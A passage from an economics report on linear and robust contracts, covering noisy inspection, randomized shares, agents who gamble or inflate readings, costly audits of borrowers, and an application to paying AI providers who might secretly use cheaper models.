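| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 24.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 49.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 0.59 | 26.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.57 | 28.5 | 1.9 |

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the true share falls from 0.61 to 0.57 while the bonus rises from 24.5 to 28.5. Each unit of incentive now costs the principal more, so she provides slightly less. The bonus still rises because the correction for the inspector's errors raises it by more than the weaker incentive lowers it.

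The principal loses less from setting the wrong bonus here than when the agent can only work or shirk. Her guarantee would be 1.4 if she ignored the inspector's errors and kept the bonus at 24.5, and 1.7 if she corrected for them in full and raised it to 30.6.

The best bonus can also fall. Suppose work succeeds only one time in five but a success is worth 160, so the average outcome is still 32. If an inspector passes every good project and 4 percent of bad ones, the best bonus falls from 98 to 93. Most projects are bad even when the agent works, so false passes account for a larger share of the payments.

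The guarantee disappears when k reaches (E[y] − c)²/(4c). In the original example, this threshold is 8.3, which k reaches when f is about 17 percent of t. If the inspector is equally likely to be wrong about good and bad projects, no bonus for passing guarantees the principal a profit once the error rate exceeds a limit of just under 15 percent.

### A pass mark can do better with more than two outcomes

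With more outcomes, the support-line proof can fail in two ways. First, the line describes the agent's average pay for each true outcome, and it may be impossible to produce those averages with non-negative payments for readings. Second, even if it is possible, the payments may include a fixed amount that the principal can't remove without making some of them negative.

The example with outcomes of 0, 20 and 40 shows how this can favor a pass mark. Suppose the inspector makes these mistakes:

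| True outcome | Chance of reading 0 | Chance of reading 20 | Chance of reading 40 | Average reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 22 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 |

When the outcome is y, the average reading is 4 + 0.9y, so a contract linear in the reading gives the agent average pay that is affine in the outcome. The best such contract has a slope of 0.64 on the reading and guarantees the principal 2.2.

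The principal can instead pay 25.8 for a reading of 40 and nothing for any other. A worthless outcome never produces a reading of 40, so the agent gets nothing for it. He can earn 6.6 by working, since 72 percent of his readings are then 40, and the principal keeps at least 0.55 for each unit she pays. This rule guarantees her 3.6, the most that any deterministic rule based on these readings can guarantee.

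With perfect verification, the principal could improve a pass-mark contract by also paying for an outcome of 20. Here, a worthless outcome is read as 20 one time in five, so she would sometimes make that payment for a worthless outcome, which would cost her more than the stronger guarantee is worth.

This example shows that linear contracts are not always best when the agent's options are unknown and the inspector makes mistakes. No published theorem appears to identify the best contract for inspection errors in general. Liu and colleagues come close when they look for the contract with the best profit guarantee in a model of noisy product experiments, but they consider only affine contracts.

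### When the other party is an organization

A principal may hire a company whose manager signs the contract and pays someone else to do the work. In *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, Walton and Carroll (2022) ask when a linear contract still gives the principal the best guarantee, whatever the other party's internal structure.

They list the distributions of outcomes that the principal thinks could follow from each contract, and prove that linear contracts are best if these responses meet two conditions:

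- Richness. If one distribution is a possible response to a contract, so is any other with the same average outcome and at least as high an average payment. The principal therefore has to fear that the other party will collect as much as it can for a given average outcome.
- Responsiveness. Suppose a new contract pays at least as much as the old one for every distribution that was a possible response, and no more for some distribution that wasn't. That distribution must still not be a possible response.

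A single agent who maximizes his expected payoff meets the second condition, because he has no reason to switch to an option that has become relatively less rewarding. An organization may not meet it. Walton and Carroll compare three versions of a chain in which the principal pays a supervisor, the supervisor pays a worker, and the principal knows only some of the worker's options.

| What the supervisor knows | Is a linear contract always best for the principal? |
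|---|---|
| All of the worker's options | Yes |
| Possibly more options than the principal, but perhaps not all | Yes |
| Only what the principal knows | No |

In the last two versions, the supervisor also chooses her contract for the worst case. The version in which she knows no more than the principal satisfies Richness but not Responsiveness.

Walton and Carroll also prove a partial converse. In this version, the other party can produce different goods, and the principal can place any values on them. Under a stronger form of Richness, if Responsiveness fails between contracts that could plausibly be optimal, then for some set of values a nonlinear contract is strictly better than every linear one.

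Their theorem doesn't remove the problem with false passes, because it assumes the principal can pay according to output. Treating a pass as one of the goods wouldn't help either, because the principal would need to know what a pass is worth to her. That value depends on how likely the project was to be good, and therefore on what the agent did.

### Choosing the share at random

Carroll's theorem compares contracts that the principal chooses with certainty. She can guarantee herself more by drawing the contract at random and showing it to the agent before he acts. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proved that whenever the best linear contract has a positive slope, choosing between it and a slightly flatter one by coin toss gives her a strictly higher guarantee.

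In the original example with perfect verification, suppose the principal tosses a coin between shares of 0.612 and 0.5. If she offered 0.5 for certain, the worst case would be a free action with an average outcome of 8. But a free action must yield at least 12.4 on average to attract the agent at a share of 0.612. An agent who has such an action will also use it at a share of 0.5, where a free action needs to yield only 8 to attract him. The average outcome is therefore at least 12.4 whichever way the coin lands, and half the time the principal pays a smaller share of it. Her guarantee rises from 4.8 to 5.5.

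Could a random choice among more complicated contracts do even better? Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, show that it could not. For any random choice among a finite number of contracts, the principal can replace each contract with a linear one, keep the probabilities the same, and do at least as well. The best approach is to draw the share from a continuous range between zero and some maximum α*, with:

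probability that the share is at most α = ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − α*).

When the principal knows of only one productive action, α* solves α* + (1 − α*)ln(1 − α*) = c/E[y], and her guarantee is (1 − α*)E[y]. In the example, α* is 0.73 and the guarantee is 8.7, compared with 4.8 for the best single contract. Half of the shares she draws are below 0.48, and about a third are too small to make the known action worthwhile for the agent. But 27 percent are above 0.612, the share he would get without the draw.

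Peng and Tang show that the advantage of randomizing grows without limit as the cost of work approaches the average outcome it produces. If work cost 28.8 instead of 12, the best single contract would guarantee 0.08 and the best random contract would guarantee 0.65.

The principal should count on this gain only if the agent's options don't depend on which contract she draws. One set of options then has to be bad for her across all the contracts she might offer, which limits how bad it can be for each. If she fears that the agent will have the worst possible options for whichever contract she draws, randomizing gains her nothing. Kambhampati and colleagues find it reasonable to assume that the options don't depend on the draw when the uncertainty is about the agent or the technology, since a lottery held just before the offer shouldn't change either.

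Randomizing also helps when the inspector makes mistakes. Extending their calculation to the pass-or-fail inspection, the best guarantee is the maximum over α of:

[α(E[y] + k) − c] / [−ln(1 − α)] − k.

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this is 6.6, compared with 1.9 for the best single bonus. The principal draws true shares of up to 0.69, which correspond to bonuses of up to 34.

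## What if the agent can influence the reading?

So far, the agent has had no influence over the inspector's errors. If he can influence them, the case for linear pay depends on what he can do. If he can add risk to his results, linear contracts become more attractive, because he will gamble under many other contracts. If he can raise the reading without improving the outcome, a linear contract may still be the best kind, but its slope should be lower and is sometimes zero. If he alone sees the outcome and reports it himself, the best contract is not linear, and he will sometimes lie.

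### Gambling to reach a pass mark

In the earlier example with readings of 0, 1 and 2, a pass mark that paid 40 for a 2 and nothing otherwise cost the principal 20 on average, compared with 26 under a linear contract. Now suppose the agent can see when his project is heading for a 1, and can take a gamble that turns it into a 0 or a 2 with equal probability. A 1 would earn him nothing, while the gamble earns him 20 on average, so he takes it. An agent who works gets a 2 half the time and is heading for a 1 in another 30 percent of cases, so his expected pay is:

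0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 = 26.

The pass mark now costs as much as the linear contract, and no other contract is cheaper. To stop the agent from gambling, the principal has to pay at least half as much for a 1 as for a 2. She still needs to pay 40 for a 2 to make him work, so she must pay at least 20 for a 1. Paying exactly 20 gives the linear contract.

Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020), in *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, prove that a linear contract is optimal whenever a risk-neutral agent with limited liability can freely add any zero-mean noise to his result. The agent gambles wherever a contract is convex, so his average pay follows the contract's concave envelope, the curve that Zuo used for unknown noise. The principal can offer that envelope directly and do at least as well. She can then replace any strictly concave contract with a linear one that pays the same for the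 worst result and leaves the agent equally well off. The linear contract pays less for other low results and more for high ones. Effort makes high results more likely, so the agent works at least as hard.

If both parties are risk neutral, other contracts can do as well as the linear one, as the pass mark does here, but the linear contract is strictly better if the principal is even slightly risk averse. Carroll's theorem on unknown actions involves a similar threat, except that his agent might also have ways to reduce risk.

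The result can also hold when the inspector makes errors. In one extension, Barron and colleagues let the agent choose a gamble before further noise occurs. If that noise averages zero whatever the gamble produces, as an unbiased inspector's errors do, a linear contract is still optimal under mild conditions. They doubt the result would hold if the agent could only add an independent random term to his output.

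Preventing gambles costs the principal more when the agent can risk worse results. Suppose he could also risk a result of −1, for which he would owe nothing because of limited liability. The principal would then have to pay him 20, 40 and 60 for results of 0, 1 and 2, and the average cost of getting him to work would rise from 26 to 46.

If gambling is costly for the agent, the principal can pay less for middling results. For example, if gambling on a 1 costs him 4, the gamble is worth only 16 to him, so she can pay 16 for a 1 and 40 for a 2. This convex contract costs her 24.8 on average. The best contract approaches the linear one as gambling becomes cheaper.

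A fixed bonus for beating a threshold can also be optimal when the agent has a narrower choice of gambles. Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, find this for a manager who controls the portfolio's risk but chooses from a limited family of distributions. The agent in Barron and colleagues' model, by contrast, can add any zero-mean noise.

If the agent is risk-averse, the principal has to make his utility, rather than his pay, concave in the result. Suppose his utility is the square root of his pay, and she offers 0, 4 and 16 for results of 0, 1 and 2. His pay rises by 4 for the first unit and 12 for the second, but his utility rises by 2 each time, so he gains nothing by exchanging a certain result of 1 for an even chance of 0 or 2. Barron and colleagues find that the best contract makes utility linear over the range where he would otherwise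 gamble, and may make it strictly concave elsewhere.

### Moving sales between periods

A salesperson can get the same benefit as a gambler by changing the timing of her sales. Suppose she gets 40 for any month with two sales, and she expects to make one sale this month and one next month. If she delays the first sale until next month, she earns 40 instead of nothing. Barron and colleagues show that if the contract is the same in every period, choosing how to spread output over time is mathematically equivalent to choosing a gamble. A linear contract is therefore optimal here too.

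Company accounts show signs of this behavior. Paul Oyer found in 1998 that firms' revenue in many industries tends to rise in the last quarter of the fiscal year and dip in the first. As Steenburgh notes, this fits the idea that nonlinear contracts lead people in the firm to vary their output over the year. But we can't tell from revenue figures alone whether salespeople or executives are responsible.

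Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, examined deals at a leading software company that paid salespeople a higher commission rate as their sales rose. Suppose such a plan pays 5 percent on quarterly sales of $500,000 and 8 percent on $1 million. A salesperson who closes two $500,000 deals in the same quarter gets $80,000, instead of $50,000 if she closes them in different quarters. She may therefore offer one customer a discount to sign early. Larkin found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial incentive to close a deal, which cost the company 6 to 8 percent of its revenue. The data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, according to Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*.

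The company may still have been right to use this plan. Kwak points out that rising commission rates could make salespeople work harder, and that the extra sales might outweigh the cost of the discounts. He also suspects that experienced salespeople would see any new plan as an attempt to cut their pay.

Even so, the loss is large compared with what a nonlinear contract might save in pay. In the three-reading example, an agent who can't gamble costs 23 percent less under the pass mark than under the linear contract. If his pay were 10 percent of revenue, this would save the principal 2.3 percent of revenue, well below the 6 to 8 percent that the software company lost. A pass mark can save far more when noise is normally distributed, but only if the mark is very high and the bonus very large, which makes gambling especially tempting. A lenient mark is safer because an agent who has already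 passed it has no reason to gamble, although he may hold back extra sales for the next period.

Gaming may also depend on how a company presents its bonuses. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* describes an experiment at 294 car dealerships that compared bonuses paid afterwards with equal bonuses paid in advance, which dealers had to return if they missed their targets. Paying in advance reduced sales by an estimated 5 percent, or $45 million over four months. Pierce and his coauthors argue that stronger incentives for gaming can explain such losses.

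Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) compared bonuses with commissions. They persuaded a pharmaceutical company with 458 sales territories to replace lump sums for reaching a quarterly quota with a commission on all sales above a lower quota. A sales group that just reached the old quota would earn the same under both plans. Productivity rose by about 24 percent, with the largest gains among weaker salespeople, and salespeople moved fewer sales between periods. Because this is a before-and-after comparison in a fast-growing market, the 24 percent estimate depends on how well the researchers separated the plan's effect from other changes.

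The commission also had a drawback. Salespeople neglected tasks more than they had under the bonus plan if those tasks didn't directly produce sales. At this company, visits to pharmacies brought in orders immediately, while visits to doctors helped sales only indirectly. Under the bonus plan, salespeople who had reached their quota had little to gain from further sales, so they had more time for other tasks.

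### Raising the reading without raising the outcome

Some agents can improve a reading without producing anything the principal values. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her geography classes answers to statewide test questions to improve her performance rating.

Suppose the reading is a + m, where a is useful effort and m is manipulation. These cost the agent ca²/2 and km²/2. Under a contract with slope β, he chooses a = β/c and m = β/k. Without limited liability, the principal again keeps the whole surplus, which is now the value of his effort minus both costs:

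β/c − β²/(2c) − β²/(2k).

The best slope is:

β = 1 / (1 + c/k).

If c is 1 and k is 4, the best slope is 0.8, even though the agent is risk neutral and the reading has no random error. The slope was the same in the earlier example with a risk-averse agent, normal noise and rcσ² = 0.25, because 1/k has the same effect as rσ². Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manipulation can lead to the same incentives as noise if its cost takes the right form. As manipulation becomes easier, k and the best slope both approach zero.

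An honest agent can cause a similar problem if the reading gives some tasks too much weight and others too little. George Baker, an economist at Harvard, analyzed this distortion in papers published in 1992 and 2002. Suppose the agent chooses how much care and speed to provide, at a cost of a₁²/2 and a₂²/2. Each unit of care is worth b₁ to the principal and raises the reading by g₁. The corresponding figures for speed are b₂ and g₂. With slope β, the agent provides βg₁ units of care and βg₂ units of speed, which creates a surplus of:

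β(b₁g₁ + b₂g₂) − β²(g₁² + g₂²)/2.

The best slope is therefore:

β = (b₁g₁ + b₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²).

The table shows the results when a unit of care is worth 4 and a unit of speed is worth 3.

| Effect of care on reading | Effect of speed on reading | Best slope | Care provided | Speed provided | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.96 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
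| 0 | 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| −3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five readings respond equally strongly to effort overall, since g₁² + g₂² is always 25. The slope falls only because the readings track value less closely. In the last row, care lowers the reading, as it might if the inspector counted how many customers the agent served. Any positive slope would then encourage speed and discourage care, and the gain from more speed would exactly cancel the loss from less care.

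The best slope here is the cosine of the angle between the arrows (b₁, b₂) and (g₁, g₂). If the reading is also noisy and the agent is risk averse, the denominator of the formula includes an extra rσ², which lowers the best slope further.

These calculations assume a linear contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom justify this assumption with their 1987 model, in which a linear contract is still optimal when the agent has several tasks.

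Strong incentives can also do harm when tasks compete for the agent's time. Suppose a test measures a teacher's work on basic skills perfectly but doesn't measure her work on encouraging curiosity, some of which she would do without extra pay. Each extra unit of work on basic skills takes away γ units of work on curiosity. If a unit of each is worth B₁ and B₂, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the slope reduces to:

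β = B₁ − γB₂.

If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and γ is 0.5, the slope should be 0.5. If teaching curiosity is worth 2 instead, the slope should be zero, even though the test is perfectly accurate. When the two kinds make each other easier, γ is negative and the slope should be greater than B₁.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use a similar argument to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, even though delays are common. A homeowner can measure delays but not courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a contractor enjoys his work enough to put in some effort for a fixed wage, and will divide that effort between tasks as the homeowner wishes. If he got a bonus for speed, he would put all his effort into speed. A fixed wage is therefore best when the unmeasured qualities are essential, even if the contractor is risk-neutral.

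The same model could explain why fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit performance pay. A franchisee benefits from the restaurant's long-term value, so he has a reason to protect it even when current sales are very profitable for him. A manager who got a large share of current sales would have no such reason.

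A principal with an unbiased reading for every task can avoid this distortion. In *Linear Contracts in Multitasking*, Zuo (2024) considers cost functions where doubling every effort multiplies the total cost by 2^h. The best slope for each task is then its value divided by h, even if the tasks compete for the agent's time. With quadratic costs, h is 2, so the best slopes for tasks worth 4 and 3 per unit are 2 and 1.5.

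### When only the agent sees the outcome

Sometimes the principal has to ask the agent what the outcome was, as when a board relies on a chief executive to report the company's results. Roger (2012), in *Optimal contract under moral hazard with soft information*, studies a risk-averse agent who chooses his effort, sees the outcome and then reports it. The principal audits every report and pays the agent nothing if the audit catches him exaggerating. An honest agent always passes, and a large exaggeration is more likely to be caught than a small one.

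A simpler version with a risk-neutral agent shows when he will lie. Suppose he gets 1 for each unit he reports, and each unit of exaggeration raises the chance of getting caught by 10 percentage points. If the true outcome is θ and he reports m, he expects to receive:

m[1 − 0.1(m − θ)].

This is highest when he reports 5 + θ/2 for outcomes below 10 and the true outcome for outcomes of 10 or more.

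| True outcome | Report | Chance of getting caught | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 30% | 4.9 |
| 8 | 9 | 10% | 8.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 10 |

The agent exaggerates most after the worst outcomes, when he has the least to lose. This weakens his incentive to work. Raising the outcome from 0 to 4 would add 4 to an honest agent's pay, but it adds only 2.4 to this agent's.

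The principal could make the agent honest by adding a fixed payment of 10 that he loses if the audit catches him. A steeper contract would increase his gain from each unit of exaggeration, so if she doubled the slope without changing the fixed payment, each unit would have to raise his chance of getting caught by 20 percentage points instead of 10 to keep him honest.

In Roger's model, the best contract does not make the agent honest after every outcome. It pays nothing for reports below some level and a rising amount above it, like a stock option. After a bad outcome, an honest report would earn the agent nothing, so he exaggerates. He may still tell the truth after good outcomes.

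Roger also finds that stronger incentives go with more accurate audits. If the agent finds effort easier or becomes less risk averse, the principal raises the agent's pay and invests more in the audit. In many earlier models, audits and pay were substitutes, so a principal who used more of one needed less of the other.

In one of those models, published by Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png in 1989, the principal gets the agent to tell the truth by paying a separate reward for honesty. Roger objects that this reward might have to be extremely large, and that executives' contracts don't usually include a bonus for not misleading shareholders. Large enough fines would also keep the agent honest, but Roger assumes that the principal cannot impose them.

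## What changes when inspection costs money?

In Roger's model, the principal audits every report. If she pays for each audit, she also has to decide which reports to check. With accurate audits, she can check a few reports at random, punish liars heavily, and share the agent's income much as a linear contract does. If audits sometimes contradict honest reports, heavy penalties become too risky for the agent. The best contract is then often standard debt, in which he makes a fixed repayment and she audits him only if he reports a low income. Costly inspection also changes contracts for hidden actions, because the principal can start with a cheap reading and buy a more detailed one only when it is worth the price.

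### Auditing a borrower

An entrepreneur borrows money for a project, and only he sees its revenue. He reports the revenue to the lender, who can pay for an audit. He can hide revenue, but he can't show money he doesn't have. Economists call this problem costly state verification. The entrepreneur dislikes risk, while the lender has many loans and doesn't mind it, so both would like the repayment to be smaller when revenue is low.

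Suppose revenue is equally likely to be 40, 80, 120 or 160. An audit costs 4, and the lender has to receive 20 on average after paying for audits. The table compares three contracts.

| Contract | Reports audited | Repayment at 40 | At 80 | At 120 | At 160 | Entrepreneur's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed repayment | None | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Equity (23 percent) | 40, 80 and 120 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 27.6 | 36.8 | 77 |
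| Standard debt | 40 | 9 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 79 |

Equity is a linear contract, since the lender gets a fixed share of revenue. A lower report always reduces the repayment, so the lender has to audit every report except the highest. Under standard debt, the entrepreneur repays the same amount for any report of 80 or more, so he has no reason to choose one of these reports over another. If his utility is the logarithm of what he keeps, he prefers the debt contract to both alternatives. It gives him relief when he has least, and it requires a third as many audits as equity.

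In 1979, Robert Townsend became the first to explain debt by the cost of inspection. He showed that standard debt is better than either a fixed repayment or ordinary equity when a risk-averse borrower's income is costly to verify (recounted in Duncan and Nolan, *Disputes, debt, and equity*, 2019).

### Random audits bring back equity

Townsend assumed that the lender either always audits a given report or never does. He suspected that random audits would be better. Kim Border and Joel Sobel confirmed this in 1987, as did Mookherjee and Png in 1989.

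Suppose the lender in the example takes 20 percent of revenue and seizes everything if an audit exposes a lie. An entrepreneur with revenue of 160 keeps 128 if he reports it honestly. If he reports 40, he keeps 152 unless she audits him, in which case he keeps nothing. Auditing 16 percent of reports of 40 is enough to deter him if he is risk neutral, and a lower rate is enough if he is risk averse. She needs to audit only about 11 percent of reports of 80 and about 6 percent of reports of 120. The average cost of audits falls from 3 to about 0.3, so a share of just over 20 percent now covers the lender's costs. The entrepreneur with logarithmic utility prefers this contract to the debt contract.

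The best contract with random audits isn't exactly linear. For example, honest borrowers pay less after an audit confirms their reports. But repayments vary with income even when income is high, as they do under equity.

Mookherjee and Png proved that when audits are accurate, the lender should not audit any report with certainty, unless honest borrowers who make that report would be ruined anyway. Certain audits combined with the heaviest penalty deter lying more than necessary, so she could skip some audits at random, save money, and still get honest reports. Duncan and Nolan show that the best audit probabilities stay below one even as the cost of an audit approaches zero, so low audit costs can't explain why debt is so common.

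Random audits also require the lender to keep her word. If the contract works, she expects every report to be honest, so she would rather skip the audit. Stefan Krasa and Anne Villamil showed in 2000 that non-random audits can be part of the best contract when the lender can't commit in advance.

### When an audit can contradict an honest report

Duncan and Nolan keep the assumption that the lender can commit, but make audits imperfect. Each true revenue can lead to a range of audit results, and no result rules out any revenue. A contract sets the size of the loan, the probability of an audit after each report, and a repayment that depends on the report and the audit result. The cost of an audit is proportional to the assets invested.

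Errors limit how much the lender can take from a liar. In the earlier example, suppose an audit disputes a report of 40. The lender can't demand more than 40, because the entrepreneur might be honest and have only that much. If he actually has 160, he keeps at least 120. Under 20 percent equity, he owes 32 if he reports honestly and 8 if his lie succeeds. If he is risk-neutral, he will tell the truth only if a lie has at least a 75 percent chance of being disputed, compared with 16 percent when the lender could take everything.

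An honest, risk-averse entrepreneur won't want to risk losing all 40 either. If he insists on a maximum penalty of 30, audits can't enforce this equity contract, because an entrepreneur with high revenue would rather pay 30 than the 32 he owes. Under the debt contract, he owes only 25, so a penalty of about 25 is enough if audits catch every liar.

*Disputes, Debt and Equity* (Duncan and Nolan, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, works through a case with two outcomes. An entrepreneur with logarithmic utility has 100 of his own. Each 100 invested returns about 124 with probability 0.9 and 82.5 otherwise. The lender pays 5 percent for her funds, and an audit costs 11.25 percent of the assets. The auditor always catches a liar but sometimes disputes an honest report of the low return. Their formulas give the following debt contracts.

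| | Honest reports almost never disputed | One honest low report in ten disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | 300 | 293 |
| Repayment after a high return | 330 | 321 |
| Repayment after a confirmed low report | 225 | 219 |
| Repayment after a disputed low report | 330 | 321 |
| Entrepreneur keeps after a wrongful dispute | Almost 0 | 3 |

The penalty for a disputed report is full repayment of the debt. A liar gains nothing, because he pays what he would have owed anyway. As errors become more common, the entrepreneur borrows less so that a wrongful dispute leaves him with something.

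If audits were perfect, the borrower would always gain from borrowing more. The loan stays at 300 even when errors are extremely rare, because with logarithmic utility no gain can make up for a chance of losing everything, however small.

According to the main theorem in the 2019 version, standard debt is the best of all contracts if audits are imperfect in this way and cheap enough. With small penalties, each additional audit makes lying less attractive even when the lender already audits most low reports, so she audits all of them. At high incomes, the entrepreneur values insurance less, and it isn't worth the cost of an audit and the risk of a dispute. He therefore bears all the risk at those incomes. He keeps his revenue minus a constant, so his payoff there is affine with a slope of one.

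Their definition of standard debt requires a constant repayment above some cutoff and an audit of every report below it, but it allows any cutoff. A contract that requires an audit of every report except the highest would qualify, even if its repayments rose with income as they do under equity. The theorem by itself therefore doesn't show that audits will be rare.

Duncan and Nolan give better evidence of that in a numerical example with ten possible revenues. Revenue depends on nine independent chance events, and the auditor sees only some of them. The entrepreneur has 100 and borrows 45, and an audit costs 1.2 percent of assets.

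| Pieces of luck the auditor sees | Best contract |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed repayment, no audits |
| 1 or 2 | Standard debt |
| 3 to 8 | Increasingly like equity |
| 9 | As close as desired to ideal risk sharing |

When the auditor sees two pieces, the lender audits only the two lowest revenues, which occur 4.7 percent of the time. Here, the quality of the audit changes the shape of the contract, even though the cost of the audit stays the same.

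The example also matches some facts about small American firms, but this is weak support for the theory because Duncan and Nolan chose several parameters to bring borrowing, defaults and interest rates close to the data. Even so, the model's interest rate spread is 1.7 percentage points, compared with 3.9 in the data. The model also uses a risk aversion of 0.5, although the study they cite estimates a median of 1.5 for small business owners.

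### Why heavy penalties sometimes survive errors

Patrick Bolton showed in 1987 that the heaviest possible punishment can remain best when a risk-averse agent's effort is hidden, even if audits are imperfect. Mirrlees's scheme of rare but severe punishment works similarly.

The lending model differs from Bolton's in that borrowers can hide income. In Bolton's model, the principal controls what the agent ends up with, so a penalty hurts a shirker as much as a hard worker punished by mistake. In the lending model, an honest borrower with 40 and a liar with 160 can both pay a penalty of 40, but only the honest one is left with nothing. Raising the penalty towards that limit greatly harms honest borrowers and deters liars only slightly more.

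A legal cap on penalties wouldn't have the same effect as audit errors. Duncan and Nolan (2014) point out in an earlier draft, *Disputes, Debt and Equity*, that borrowers who face accurate audits have no reason to want penalties below the cap. Random audits then remain best as long as the cap isn't trivially low.

### Free and exact inspection after a sale

A linear rule does better when inspection is free and exact. Bayrak and Bichler (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Auction Design with Deferred Inspection*, consider a seller with one item and a buyer who privately knows what it is worth to him, between 0 and 1. The buyer bids by stating his value, and a higher bid gives him a better chance of getting the item. The seller keeps the bid as a deposit, later learns his true value at no cost, and refunds part of the deposit if his bid was accurate. For example, a franchising company can see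 a franchisee's profits after the deal.

The seller doesn't know how likely each value is, only that the average is at least some amount. If this amount is 0.5, she can guarantee herself an average payment of one third by charging an honest buyer with value v:

8v/9 − 1/9.

In this report's terms, the rule is affine. The argument is similar to the one for unknown noise. If the payment schedule fell below every straight line through the guaranteed payment at 0.5, some mixture of two values averaging 0.5 would pay her less than the guarantee. So the schedule must lie on or above one of these lines, and she can use that line instead. Charging honest buyers less doesn't make lying more attractive, because a liar loses his whole deposit.

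The linear rule isn't the only one with the best guarantee. Bayrak and Bichler also find a mostly nonlinear rule that charges each honest buyer as much as possible. If values are in fact uniformly distributed, the seller's average revenue is:

| Rule | Average revenue |
|---|---|
| Best fixed price | 0.25 |
| Worst-case rule, linear payments | 0.333 |
| Worst-case rule, highest possible payments | 0.372 |
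| Best rule if she knew the distribution | 0.381 |

Linear payments are simpler, but they earn her about a tenth less than the other worst-case rule. They also require her to pay buyers with values below 1/8.

The scheme depends on exact inspection, because a buyer gets the refund only if his bid matches his value. Under the linear rule above, a buyer with a value of 0.3 deposits 0.3, has a 52 percent chance of getting the item, and receives a refund of 0.144. He just breaks even, as does every buyer with a value between 0.25 and 0.33. If the seller kept the same rule but sometimes judged accurate bids to be wrong, all of these buyers would stay away. Bayrak and Bichler leave to future research the case in which buyers are unsure of their own values.

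### Buying a second reading only when it pays

When the agent's action is hidden, the principal can use the result of a free but noisy inspection to decide whether to pay for another one. In the pass-or-fail example with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, rechecking every project that passed reduced the agent's average pay from 18.5 to 16.25. An agent who works passes 74 percent of the time, so rechecking saves the principal money if each recheck costs less than about 3.

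*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory of such schemes. Its main application is a company that pays an AI provider to answer questions or write code. The provider can secretly use a cheaper model, and checking its work thoroughly is expensive. The contract states which coarse readings lead to a detailed inspection and how much the company pays the provider after each result.

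The best contract can be very simple: the principal inspects after at most one coarse reading and rewards at most one result. Saig and colleagues prove this under three conditions:

- Given the agent's action, the detailed result is independent of the coarse reading.
- At both stages, better results become relatively more likely as the agent takes more costly actions.
- The principal wants the most costly action.

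If an inspection never leads to a payment, the principal can drop it without weakening incentives. The logic is similar to that of the likelihood-ratio bonus, which pays only for the strongest evidence of work.

Two inspections give independent readings if the second covers a fresh sample of the agent's work, such as a new batch of software bugs. If two inspectors check the same project, both readings depend on whether that project succeeded, so they aren't independent.

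Without independence, finding the best contract can be extremely hard when the agent has many possible actions. Suppose there are many ways to shirk, and a detailed inspection after any one coarse reading would reveal only a few of them. The principal must then find the cheapest set of readings whose inspection would together reveal every way of shirking. Saig and colleagues show that this problem includes a well-known hard problem about networks. Under standard assumptions in computer science, it follows that no efficient method can guarantee a profit within a fixed factor of the best.

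Inspection costs can also reduce the principal's profit to zero. In one example, work costs the agent 1 and is worth 2 to the principal, while shirking costs nothing and produces nothing. The free reading is the same in both cases, but an inspection that costs 1 reveals what he did. She has to spend 1 on the inspection and 1 on his pay to get him to work, so she earns nothing, just as she would if she let him shirk. Work would create a surplus of 1, but no contract in this class gives her any of it. If she could see the outcome for free, even a linear contract would earn her a profit.

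### Inspecting at random

If the principal can commit to inspecting at random, she can cut the cost of inspection almost to zero. In the pass-or-fail example, she could recheck one pass in ten and pay 250 if the project passed again, and nothing for passes she didn't recheck, instead of rechecking every pass and paying 25. The agent's average pay and incentives wouldn't change, but the principal would spend a tenth as much on inspection. Rechecking one pass in a hundred and paying 2,500 would be cheaper still. Because she can always save more by rechecking less often and paying more, no contract of this kind is best, as with ever-higher pass marks.

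Saig and colleagues consider two restrictions under which there is again a best contract. The first is that an inspection can only reduce the agent's pay. The second is that the principal can't promise how often she will inspect, so she will inspect at random only if she is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. In an example where each inspection costs 1, her total expected cost is 6.6 if she always inspects after a particular reading. It falls to 6.375 with random inspection under the first restriction, and to 6.315 under the second.

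Random inspection doesn't always help under these restrictions. In the pass-or-fail example, suppose the principal pays 25 for any pass unless a recheck contradicts it. Rechecking half the passes costs half as much as rechecking all of them and saves half as much pay. She should therefore recheck all or none, depending on the price of a recheck.

### Tests on language models

Saig and colleagues calculated contracts from existing data on AI models to see how much a second reading might be worth. One dataset contains answers to 805 prompts. The provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o, all older OpenAI models. The free reading showed whether an answer had more than 250 characters. The detailed inspection cost $0.30 and compared the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers assumed an answer was worth $2 to the client if it won this comparison.

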